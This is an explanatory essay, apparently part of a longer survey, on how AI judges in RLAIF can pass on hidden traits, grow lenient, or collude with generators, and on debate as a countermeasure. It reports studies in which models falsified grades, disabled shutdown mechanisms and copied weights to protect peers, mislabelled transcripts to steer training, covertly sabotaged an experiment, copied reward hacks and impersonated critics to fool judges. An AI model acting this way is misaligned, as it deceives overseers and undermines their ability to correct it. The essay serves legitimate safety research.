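In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen2.5 7B write five lists of numbers for each prompt, and used a second copy as the judge. For each list, they calculated how much an instruction to love a particular animal raised the probability the judge assigned to it. They labeled the list with the largest increase as the preferred answer and the one with the smallest as the rejected answer.

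They then trained one student on these labels with DPO and another with the labels reversed. The two students' preference for the animal differed by about 13 points for cats and for lions, but by only 1 point for pandas. A second round of training weakened the effect under DPO but strengthened it when students imitated the preferred lists instead.

This method subtracts an unbiased judge's preferences, so only the trait determines the label. Ordinary RLAIF has no such step. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the instructed judge which of two lists it preferred, students trained on its choices showed no stronger preference for the animal than students trained on the reversed choices.

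*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used a standard group-relative update and the judge's full score to train students with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The students wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that favoured one animal, and it scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list. Kim and Choi trained each student under two judges with different favourite animals and compared the results.

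The judge's preference for an animal passed to the student in 17 of 46 set-ups, at a 5% false-discovery rate. The effects were small, changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by 2% to 18%. Kim and Choi checked which animals the students named in 12 set-ups and found a change in only two, which could easily be chance.

The judges passed on the trait by giving higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their favourite animal's name, or to numbers that were larger or smaller depending on the animal. These bonuses vary from answer to answer, so subtracting the group's mean doesn't remove them. In two set-ups, Kim and Choi replaced each judge's score with the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the differences between the judges. The students still changed about as much overall, but they no longer picked up the trait.

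A common origin between judge and student mattered here as well. None of the 46 set-ups showed a clear effect when the judge came from the other model family, and neither did any of 16 tests with larger judges. These judges' scores still reflected the trait, but the lists they favoured because of it didn't push the student towards the animal.

Kim and Choi also tested judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, again scoring only meaningless lists. Six of the 12 set-ups showed a clear effect by the end of training, but in two of those the student had moved away from the judge's preference. Where students' self-descriptions shifted towards the judge's preference, the choices those descriptions implied changed by at most one percentage point.

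Preference labels can therefore carry hidden traits in the laboratory, but neither study shows that they do so in a realistic pipeline. In both studies, the clear results came from scoring how probable the judge found an entire answer. Lee and colleagues' judge instead gave the probability that one answer was better than another. This is closer to the choices that transmitted little or nothing in Magistrali and colleagues' study.

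### When the judge learns too

So far the judge has stayed fixed. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both generator and judge, so the two changed together. They started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer out of five, three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair for DPO, and the updated model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

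The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round of self-rewarding and to 20.4% after two. The grades it gave also agreed better with human rankings. It didn't improve at maths or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mostly helped the model use its existing knowledge better.

Updating the judge can also compound a bias. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it. Suppose the model is four times as likely to write answer A as answer B, so the rewards differ by ln 4. With the penalty constant β at 1, one ideal round of training multiplies the odds by four, to 16 to 1. If the judge is frozen, the next round multiplies the odds by four again, to 64 to 1. If the judge is updated, the reward difference grows to ln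 16, and the odds rise to 256 to 1. This is useful if the model's most likely answer is usually right, and harmful otherwise.

### Leniency without an aim

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the self-rewarding loop by training the judge as well. In a third role, the same model compared pairs of its own judgements and picked the more accurate one, and the judge learned from those picks. Training Llama 3 8B this way raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding without the third role.

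But the judge also became more lenient. After one round, the model in its third role picked whichever judgement gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds. The answers in that test always came from the original model, so better answers can't explain the rise.

Adding 0.6 points to every answer's score would leave the differences between answers unchanged if the scale had no maximum. With a maximum of 5, answers worth 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8 receive 4.6, 5 and 5, so the best two get the same score. The paper reports that scores bunched near the maximum, which made further progress hard to detect. Its last two rounds trained only the generator.

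*Soft-SVeRL* shows how much a judge's bias can harm the model when generator and judge share parameters throughout training. Without safeguards, the model's accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its measured reward rose. The paper calls the end state "always-yes collapse". Its remedy is to keep training the judge on examples with known verdicts and to penalise it for raising its overall approval rate.

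Training can make a judge more lenient even if neither model has leniency as a goal. Suppose a generator always claims that its answer is right, and is right 60% of the time. The generator earns a point when the judge accepts its answer, and the judge earns a point when it agrees with the generator's claim. A perfectly accurate judge earns an average of 0.6 points per answer, while one that accepts every answer earns 1. Training will favour the judge that accepts everything, although the developer only meant to reward agreement.

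Known answers can correct this, but the judge would need a lot of them. If a share w of its reward depends on them and the rest on agreement, then

accurate judge's reward = 0.6(1 − w) + w

lenient judge's reward = (1 − w) + 0.6w.

The two are equal when w is 0.5 for any accuracy below 100%, so known answers would have to supply more than half of the judge's reward. Rentschler and Roberts stabilised training with far fewer known answers, but their evaluator was not rewarded for agreeing. A developer could also reward the judge for exposing faults, which gives the judge and the generator opposing incentives.

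Later systems differ in how they reward judging. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) trains one agent to write questions, another to solve them and a third to judge. Part of the judge's reward is for giving its score in a format software can read, which a lenient judge can do as easily as a strict one. *EvoLM* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and trains a model to write the judge's rubrics, rewarding rubrics that rank pairs of answers correctly. A rubric that gives every answer full marks can't rank them, so this design doesn't reward general leniency.

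A pass rate can rise because the judge has become more lenient or because the generator has learned to exploit it. To find out which, a developer can have the new judge score old answers, as in the Meta-Rewarding test, and have the old judge score new ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used the second method. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school maths problems without step-by-step reasoning, graded its own answers and trained on the results. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The original, frozen judge also accepted 89% of the wrong answers, up from 65% before training, so the answers had become more convincing. When the model could reason in writing, it was right far more often, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was under 10 points.

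Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the generator's. In one test, a judge asked to recompute the solution while looking at the generator's answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it commit first cut this to 1.2%, and the false-positive rate stayed at zero when Zhou used this method as the training reward. The method needs questions with a definite answer and a judge that can usually find it.

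## Deliberate collusion between generator and judge

Deliberate collusion requires the generator and judge to share an aim. It therefore differs from a judge growing more lenient during training without any aim, or a generator seeking reward without the judge's help. In experiments, some judges have knowingly given wrong verdicts to protect another model or a behaviour they value. Those experiments tested only the judge, and none included a generator that expected its help.

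### What the judge has to know and want

Suppose a developer is training a generator to stop refusing a certain kind of request, but both the generator and the judge prefer that it keep refusing. The generator appears to accept such a request but leaves out part of the work without disclosing it. The judge detects the omission and gives the response a full score anyway, so training reinforces the omission.

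This is collusion only if the judge meets four conditions. It must notice the omission, or the high mark is just a mistake. It must see the generator as worth helping, perhaps because the two are copies or want the same outcome. It must have an aim that the high mark serves, which here is preserving the habit of refusing. And it must expect the generator to keep leaving work out, because a judge that thinks the generator will do the whole task next time regardless of its mark has nothing to gain from a false verdict.

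### When passing faults pays

The table gives invented payoffs for this example. Each cell shows the generator's payoff, then the judge's.

| | Judge passes omissions | Judge reports omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Generator leaves work out | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Generator does all the work | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the generator leaves work out and the judge passes it, each gets 2 points. Either would drop to 0 by changing its behavior alone, so the arrangement is stable. Honest work with an honest judge is also stable, because a generator that starts leaving work out loses a point, and a judge that starts passing omissions gains nothing while there are none to pass. Which arrangement the models settle into depends on what each expects the other to do.

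Now suppose the developer gives the judge 3 points for each real omission it reports. When the generator leaves work out, the judge reports the omission, because passing the incomplete work would earn it only 2 points. The generator then does better by doing all the work, and honesty is the only stable arrangement left.

The developer has to confirm the reports, or the judge could earn points by inventing omissions. If the developer has time to check only one report in ten and rewards only confirmed ones, each confirmed report has to earn more than 20 points for reporting to beat passing on average. A reward also works only on a judge that is being trained. If the judge is frozen while the generator trains, the developer has to train it to report accurately beforehand and hope that it still does so when its verdicts are used to train the generator.

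Rewarding one agent for blocking another's misconduct can fail when the two interact repeatedly. Paul Christiano's essay *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) illustrates this with two agents that can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns a point. If the other agent blocks it, the blocker earns a point and the thief loses two. If the game goes on indefinitely, both agents can steal every day and leave each other alone, because each knows the other would retaliate. This can happen even though blocking earns a point on any single day, which seems to make stealing a bad choice.

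Blocking once earns an extra point that day. If the other agent then blocks every later theft, the blocker loses a point every day afterward. The truce therefore holds as long as each agent values tomorrow's points at least half as much as today's. Two models that took turns grading each other and kept a record of the results could reach a similar truce. An ordinary judge grades each answer in a fresh call with no record of earlier ones, so it cannot retaliate.

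### Why copies might coordinate without communicating

Before leaving work out, the generator in the table has to estimate the probability p that the judge will pass the omission. Leaving work out earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. If the generator estimates p at 10% for an unfamiliar judge, leaving work out would lose 0.7 points on average, so it does the work.

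If the judge is a copy of the generator, the generator can predict the judge's decision from what it would do in the judge's place. If it would pass the omission, p may be close to 1. The judge can predict the generator's behavior in the same way, so neither has to send a message or make an agreement.

People can also coordinate without talking. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people often do it by choosing an option that stands out. For example, two people who have to name the same city without conferring might both name the capital. Two copies of a model have an advantage here, because the same options are likely to stand out to both.

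Being alike doesn't determine what the copies will do, though. A model that would report the omission will predict that its copy will report it too, so copies of an honest model would coordinate on honesty. These predictions can also fail, because the generator and judge get different prompts, choose tokens partly at random, and become different models if training updates the generator while the judge is frozen.

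How a model reasons about its copy also matters. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should consider what its own decision implies about a copy's decision. Under others, it should treat the copy's decision as fixed, in which case a judge offered 3 points for reporting would take them. Christiano points out that developers have considerable influence over which kind of reasoning a system uses, because they choose how to train it.

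### The dispute over whether designers can prevent collusion

In 2022 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that designers can create conditions in which collusion between highly capable AI systems fails. He disputed the assumption, held by many safety researchers, that several such systems would inevitably collude and act as one. The last column of the table applies his conditions to ordinary RLAIF with a single judge.

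| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | RLAIF with one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Few | Many | Two |
| Effect of one honest model | Collusion survives | Collusion fails | An honest judge is enough to stop it |
| Similarity | Shared history and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Often the same family |
| Communication | Free | A few narrow channels | Answers go to the judge, and only scores come back |
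| Decisions | Repeated, with visible results | One at a time, with little visibility | Very many, but the judge remembers none |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared | Both may have read about AI feedback in pretraining |

Drexler adds that the conditions that hinder collusion are often ones developers want anyway. A varied group of models produces better answers, and independent critics catch more mistakes.

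Adding models makes collusion much less likely to succeed if they decide independently. Suppose each has a 10% chance of exposing a fault that the others want to hide. Two models both keep quiet 81% of the time, while 20 all keep quiet only 12% of the time. If the 20 are copies that always decide alike, they all keep quiet 90% of the time. Drexler accepts that copies will give the same deceptive answer to the same input, and says that designers should sometimes count them as a single source. Adding models also helps less if one report isn't enough to trigger a check. In a majority vote, for example, the colluding models can outvote an honest one.

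Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, replied that this underestimates the systems. If 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, he thinks it is hubris to expect a human design to stop them, since they may find a strategy that no human thought of. They wouldn't need to share goals, as long as their goals weren't exact opposites. They could also predict one another's reasoning well enough to make a deal, but people couldn't predict theirs well enough to join it.

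Others in the exchange thought that some of these considerations also favour honesty. If people retire any model they catch deceiving them, one honest model out of 20 can get the other 19 shut down, so each has a reason to defect first. If the systems can read one another's intentions, those that are partly on humanity's side can also find one another.

Drexler and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different claims. Drexler says only that some arrangements resist collusion, so an example of one that doesn't does not refute him. A critic found this standard unhelpful because developers have to bet on particular arrangements. The critic also thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak systems made with today's methods might fail to cooperate, but he doubted they could do anything important enough before stronger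 ones arrived. Drexler thought they could, by helping people design and test defences.

For present-day judges, then, the two disagree less than it seems, and experiments can settle more of the question than arguments about superintelligence can.

Christiano had remarked seven years earlier that fear of collusion was leading people to dismiss many otherwise promising approaches. He doubts that the fear is justified, mainly because of how training works. Suppose a developer trains a judge to spot omissions, and the judge lets one through. The training update shifts the judge towards slightly different versions of itself that would have reported the omission in that same answer. Any favour the generator might return later has no effect on the update.

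For well-behaved problems there is a mathematical guarantee:

total loss of the judge in training ≤ total loss of any fixed alternative judge on the same answers + a remainder,

where the remainder grows more slowly than the number of answers. One possible alternative is a judge that always reports omissions. A judge that kept passing them would eventually fall further behind this alternative than the guarantee allows.

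The guarantee holds for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest point, but training a language model is not a convex problem. Christiano concedes that training might produce a model that pursues long-term goals of its own, and such a model could collude even though training never rewarded collusion. His argument also requires that the judge learn from correct verdicts, so it offers no protection when the developer rewards the judge for agreeing with the generator.

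Another researcher in the debate found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed ensembles, but agreed with Yudkowsky about two models in an unconstrained game, where the chance of collusion probably approaches certainty as the models become superhuman. RLAIF with one judge is closer to the two-player case. The same researcher prefers methods in which an exact procedure checks every step, so a clever AI can speed up a search but can't make its result wrong. Two colluding models would then have little to gain.

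### Models that protect other models from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model will falsify a grade to help another model. The researchers placed eight models in a fictional company, each as a "critic" that had to evaluate another AI agent or manage the server holding that agent's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Doing the job properly would get the other agent shut down, and nobody asked the critic to prevent this.

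In one grading task, the critic scored 20 of the other agent's answers against a benchmark, knowing that a low total would retire the agent. The experimenters had chosen answers that should fail. In another grading task, the critic had to give a grade from A to C based on a year of financial results. The results showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines required a C, which meant shutdown. Other tasks gave the critic a chance to switch off the shutdown mechanism or copy the agent's weights to a safe server. The critic learned about its history with the agent from company files or stored memories, which gave a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

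All eight models protected the other agent in at least some tests, sometimes by deliberately putting errors in their evaluations. They protected cooperative agents more often, but also protected agents they recognised as uncooperative. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the most extreme results from an earlier version that covered seven of the models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted agent in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied an agent's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to act openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal.

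Some critics clearly knew that they were grading falsely. The experimenters gave the models a private scratch pad and told them that no one would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash used it to weigh an accurate score against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and noted that this would raise the total above the shutdown threshold. In terms of the earlier example, the judge had detected the fault and had a goal that a false verdict would serve. However, the other agent had no part in the plan, because it existed only as a name and some prepared answers in the files.

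In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang ran a separate test on four models and found more varied behavior. Some overrode the shutdown, some refused on principle, and some complied fully. Mentioning another agent also made models protect themselves more. GPT-4o's rate of resisting its own shutdown rose from 1% of trials to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%.

An independent team later repeated the main experiments on five of the models Potter and colleagues had tested, with 50 trials for each combination of model, task and relationship. In most tasks, the critics again protected trusted agents more than distrusted ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues re-ran Gemini 3 Flash with unchanged code, their results also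 changed, so Google may have changed the model. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

### Loyalty to AI, reluctance to harm or role-play

The replication's most useful addition was a test that kept the history and the task the same but replaced the AI agent with a human employee, whom the company would dismiss for a low score. Across four models, the critics inflated scores for the employee about as much as for the AI agent. They hadn't mistaken the employee for an AI, since a separate model that read only their reports identified the employee as a person at least 99.8% of the time.

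This counts against the idea that the models were loyal to AI as a group. It doesn't prove that they treat people and AI agents exactly alike, because when two rates are near 50% and each comes from 50 trials, a difference of up to about 20 points can easily be chance. But any special loyalty to AI would have to be small compared with the general tendency to spare whoever was being graded.

A general reluctance to harm explains more of the results. It would account for why the models protected people and uncooperative agents, and why Claude Haiku 4.5 talked about ethics and appeals. Safety training teaches models to avoid harming others, and they may extend this to the harm a low grade would cause. The models protected trusted partners more strongly, which suggests that something like the gratitude or favouritism common in human stories about colleagues also plays a part.

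The models could also be acting out such a story. A fictional company, a partner with a trust score of 9.5 and an imminent shutdown all suggest a plot in which one character saves another. Potter and colleagues list role-play as a possible explanation, along with patterns copied from training text and a real motive to preserve other models. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also copied weights frequently when the researchers ran the scenario in software that companies use for real AI agents. That setting is more realistic, but the scenario still had the same plot.

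The replication's other tests don't settle the matter. In the Qwen3.5 family, the behaviour mostly became less common as models got larger, though not steadily. More reasoning made it more common in Gemini 3 Flash and less common in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. When Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it almost always acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification. The behaviour therefore wasn't an oversight in that model, but it could still have been role-play, because a model can knowingly break an instruction in character.

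The explanations differ on whether collusion should be expected in ordinary training. A judge in RLAIF usually receives a question and an answer, with no named partner, no shared history and no threat of shutdown, so little would trigger role-play or reluctance to harm. Only a standing loyalty to the generator would still apply, and the comparison with the human employee gives little support for that explanation. A developer could reintroduce the problem by telling the judge the consequences of its verdicts.

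### Judges that learn what their verdicts will do

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding such a statement to an otherwise ordinary grading prompt. Three judges labelled 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the prompt included a warning that low-scoring models would be retrained or permanently withdrawn, and in others a promise that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

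On two sets of safety questions, each of these statements made the judges slightly more lenient, lowering the share of answers they called unsafe by about 3 percentage points on average. The largest drop on those sets, from 33.1% to 23.3%, occurred when a version of DeepSeek-R1 judged borderline answers and the prompt promised wider release.

Gupta and colleagues find that last result paradoxical, because a judge ought to be stricter about a model that will reach millions of people. It makes more sense if the judge is trying to help the model it is grading, since a high score would earn that model a wider release. But the judges might just as well become lenient whenever a prompt stresses that the evaluation is important. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it had no prompt that stressed the evaluation's importance without mentioning what would happen to the graded model.

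The paper also reports that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did not mention the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments, which would make the bias very hard to monitor. But this figure comes from a keyword search that included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". It would be odd for a judge never to use these words when discussing thousands of answers, many of them harmful, so the search may have failed.

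Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's research blog. They took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others the surveillance of citizens. A judge then had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. Sonnet clearly hadn't, so the correct label was "non-compliant". They told the judge in its prompt that transcripts with this label would serve as negative examples, to discourage such behaviour in future models.

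As a judge, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls, and four other Claude models did so in 62% to 83%. The rate was 11.1% for GPT-5.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4 and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. Some Claude judges wrote in their reasoning that the label "non-compliant" was literally correct but would teach future models to obey harmful orders.

Lynch and colleagues then changed the prompt while keeping the transcripts the same. The table shows the effect on Mythos Preview.

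| What the prompt told the judge | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" transcripts become negative examples | 85.6% |
| No stated consequence | 27.8% |
| "Compliant" transcripts become negative examples | 16.7% |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% |
| As in the first row, with an option to decline | 4.4% |

The third row is the most informative because most of the errors disappeared when the correct label no longer put the refusals at risk. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% in the same comparison. A judge that had misunderstood the word "compliant" would have made the same mistake in both cases.

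The results in the last two rows are worse than they look. With the stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused. When the Claude judges could decline, they usually did, and none of them gave the correct label. A refusal is much safer than a false label, because the developer can see it and send the transcript to a person. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a wrong label in 26.7% of the calls where it could decline.

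This comes closer to collusion in RLAIF than the shutdown experiments do, because the judge knows the correct verdict and falsifies it to control what training does to a model. But the judge has no partner, since the model in the transcripts had refused openly and wasn't relying on a friendly judge. Most of the judges' reasoning was about protecting a kind of behaviour, and it isn't clear that they cared which model had shown it. In some of its reasoning, though, Opus 4.8 treated the trained model as a future version of itself and described an honest label as "manipulating my own development".

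Lynch and colleagues worry that one model could sabotage a training run and a judge that shares its objection could cover it up. They found both behaviours, but only separately, and collusion requires both to occur in models that work together. In another of their scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on a model and secretly disabled the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. But it was also the judge that mislabelled least, and the Claude models that mislabelled most never covertly sabotaged that experiment.

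The comparison between companies is unreliable because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models hold strongly, and other judges might falsify labels over other issues. The choice of transcripts also limits how far the results apply to ordinary grading, since a judge has no obvious moral reason to mark $80 as correct when a coat costs $75. The risk is greater when AI feedback is meant to change a model's values, as in training for harmlessness, because the judge's own values may favor a particular result.

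Leaving the consequences out of the prompt is an easy but incomplete precaution. Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8% of transcripts when the prompt omitted the consequences but still mentioned that the labels were for training. In the errors the researchers inspected from that condition, the judges gave other reasons, such as that the model had obeyed some higher instruction.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

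Models can also end up cheating together without trying to help each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6-Luna.

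When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These agents weren't protecting their teammate by copying its cheat, because the teammate had already submitted its code and gained nothing from the copying. Most agents also repeated the cheat when Vaid presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84, compared with all 84 when it appeared under a teammate's name).

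Vaid suggests that the label "accepted" works as permission. When Vaid added one line about an audit reversing the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid also trained a probe on a small open model to detect when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. The readings were scaled so that an agent working alone scored 0 and one with explicit permission scored 1. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. But most agents still cheated after the reversal, so the record of the earlier cheat probably also helped by showing them a method that worked.

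In one of the experiments, Vaid had GPT-5.6-Luna review submissions from workers that were also GPT-5.6-Luna. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so sharing all its parameters with the workers didn't lead it to collude with them, at least when it had no stake in the result. Rejection didn't stop the cheating from spreading, however. After seeing the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 of the 172 workers cheated.

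Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Each agent was responding only to what it saw, though from outside this could easily look like a conspiracy. Once the examples were gone, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their next problem. In a separate test where the first problem stayed in the conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

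Models also differ a great deal here. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that even small models that had learned to cheat in training could spread cheating to stronger ones through code and shared memory. Vaid notes that in that study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a developer can't assume that one company's models won't copy cheats.

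Copying and collusion need different remedies. A reward for reporting faults changes what a colluding judge stands to gain, but these agents had nothing to gain from one another. An early warning did help them. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. The same reasoning applies in RLAIF to any judge or generator that can read earlier answers and their scores, because one wrongly accepted answer could become an example for the rest.

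## Training a critic against the generator

A judge that overlooks a mistake may still recognise it once someone points it out. In debate, a second model, the critic, argues against the generator's answer before the judge decides. The critic's reward rises when the generator's falls, so it gains nothing by helping to hide a fault. In the largest experiment so far, training this way kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, though the critic also learned to mislead the judge. It is less clear whether opposed rewards would stop deliberate collusion.

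### Why the rewards must be opposed

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue over a question in short statements. A human picks the winner, and each copy tries to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In the coat example, a judge who believes that equal percentage changes cancel might accept $80. If a critic objects that the second 25% comes off $100, the judge only has to work out a quarter of 100.

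The same approach can work on problems too long for the judge to check. Suppose a generator states how many prime numbers there are below a million. It also has to give the count for each half of the range, and if the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too. The critic picks a false one, the generator splits that range again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

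Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go when the number of turns is limited. Without debate, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. They treat the result as an analogy, since real debaters miss arguments and real judges make mistakes.

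If the generator earns a reward of r and the critic earns 1 − r, their rewards always add up to 1. Suppose an objection would lower r from 0.75 to 0.25. A critic that withholds it loses 0.5, and the generator gains the same amount. No arrangement makes both better off, which rules out a truce like the one between Christiano's two cookie thieves, who both gained from leaving each other alone. Irving and colleagues point out that remembering past debates doesn't change the best strategy when the rewards are opposed.

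Seemingly harmless changes to the rewards can reintroduce the incentive to collude. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of rewarding both debaters when both answers seem good, or penalising both when a debate is inconclusive. Each debater then has a reason to stay quiet about the other's faults. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides for honesty, but nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, so both debaters could earn it by telling consistent lies.

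Most early experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate. They found that debate helped judges who lacked information the debaters had, but helped less reliably when the judge could see everything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters and reported that judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

### A generator and critic in one model

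An experiment by Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced the claim about weaker judges that Wang later tested. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both generator and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

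The problems were competition mathematics with known answers. The team used those answers to measure progress but kept them out of the debate rewards. The generator wrote a solution, the critic replied within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Both players could reason privately before writing. Only the generator's first answer matters after training, so the critic's only purpose is to improve the reward.

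The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FN be the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A value of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The judge in the coat example accepted five of six right answers and one of four wrong ones, so its MCC is (15 − 1)/24, or 0.58. MCC helps spot a judge that accepts nearly everything. If a generator gets 90 of 100 problems right and the judge rejects only one wrong answer, the judge's accuracy is 91% but its MCC is only 0.30.

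Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the generator's accuracy fell. The generator learned to add passages impersonating the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, though the judge hadn't changed.

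One late example involved a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The generator's solution assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch and gave 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed by lunch or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. The solution also claimed that "Bob can't find flaws", using the prompts' name for the critic, although this run had no critic. The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer.

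With a critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The generator no longer impersonated anyone, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, it based its answer on a supposed minimum for the sum of three numbers. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers gave that sum, and the judge ruled against the generator.

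| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| Correct answers | 1 | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

Training on the correct answers gives a rough ceiling, so the share of the gap that debate recovered is

(0.7474 − 0.7263)/(0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211/0.0467, or 45%.

That percentage comes from a gain of only 2.1 percentage points, and the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 0.7585, the same gain would be 66% of the gap. The team also warns that its statistics overstate certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

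The plateau probably matters more than the peak, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so can't stop training at the peak.

Part of the plateau might come from smaller training updates, though, which could delay exploitation even if the critic contributed nothing. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The next experiment is less open to this doubt because it also compares two versions of debate.

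### A weaker judge and an extra reply

The team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself and had to rely more on what the players wrote.

Without a critic, the generator quickly exploited this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the generator respond to the critic slowed it further. With this rebuttal, the generator's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with one critique and the ordinary judge. A rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge in preliminary runs, apparently because one critique was already enough to keep its verdicts accurate.

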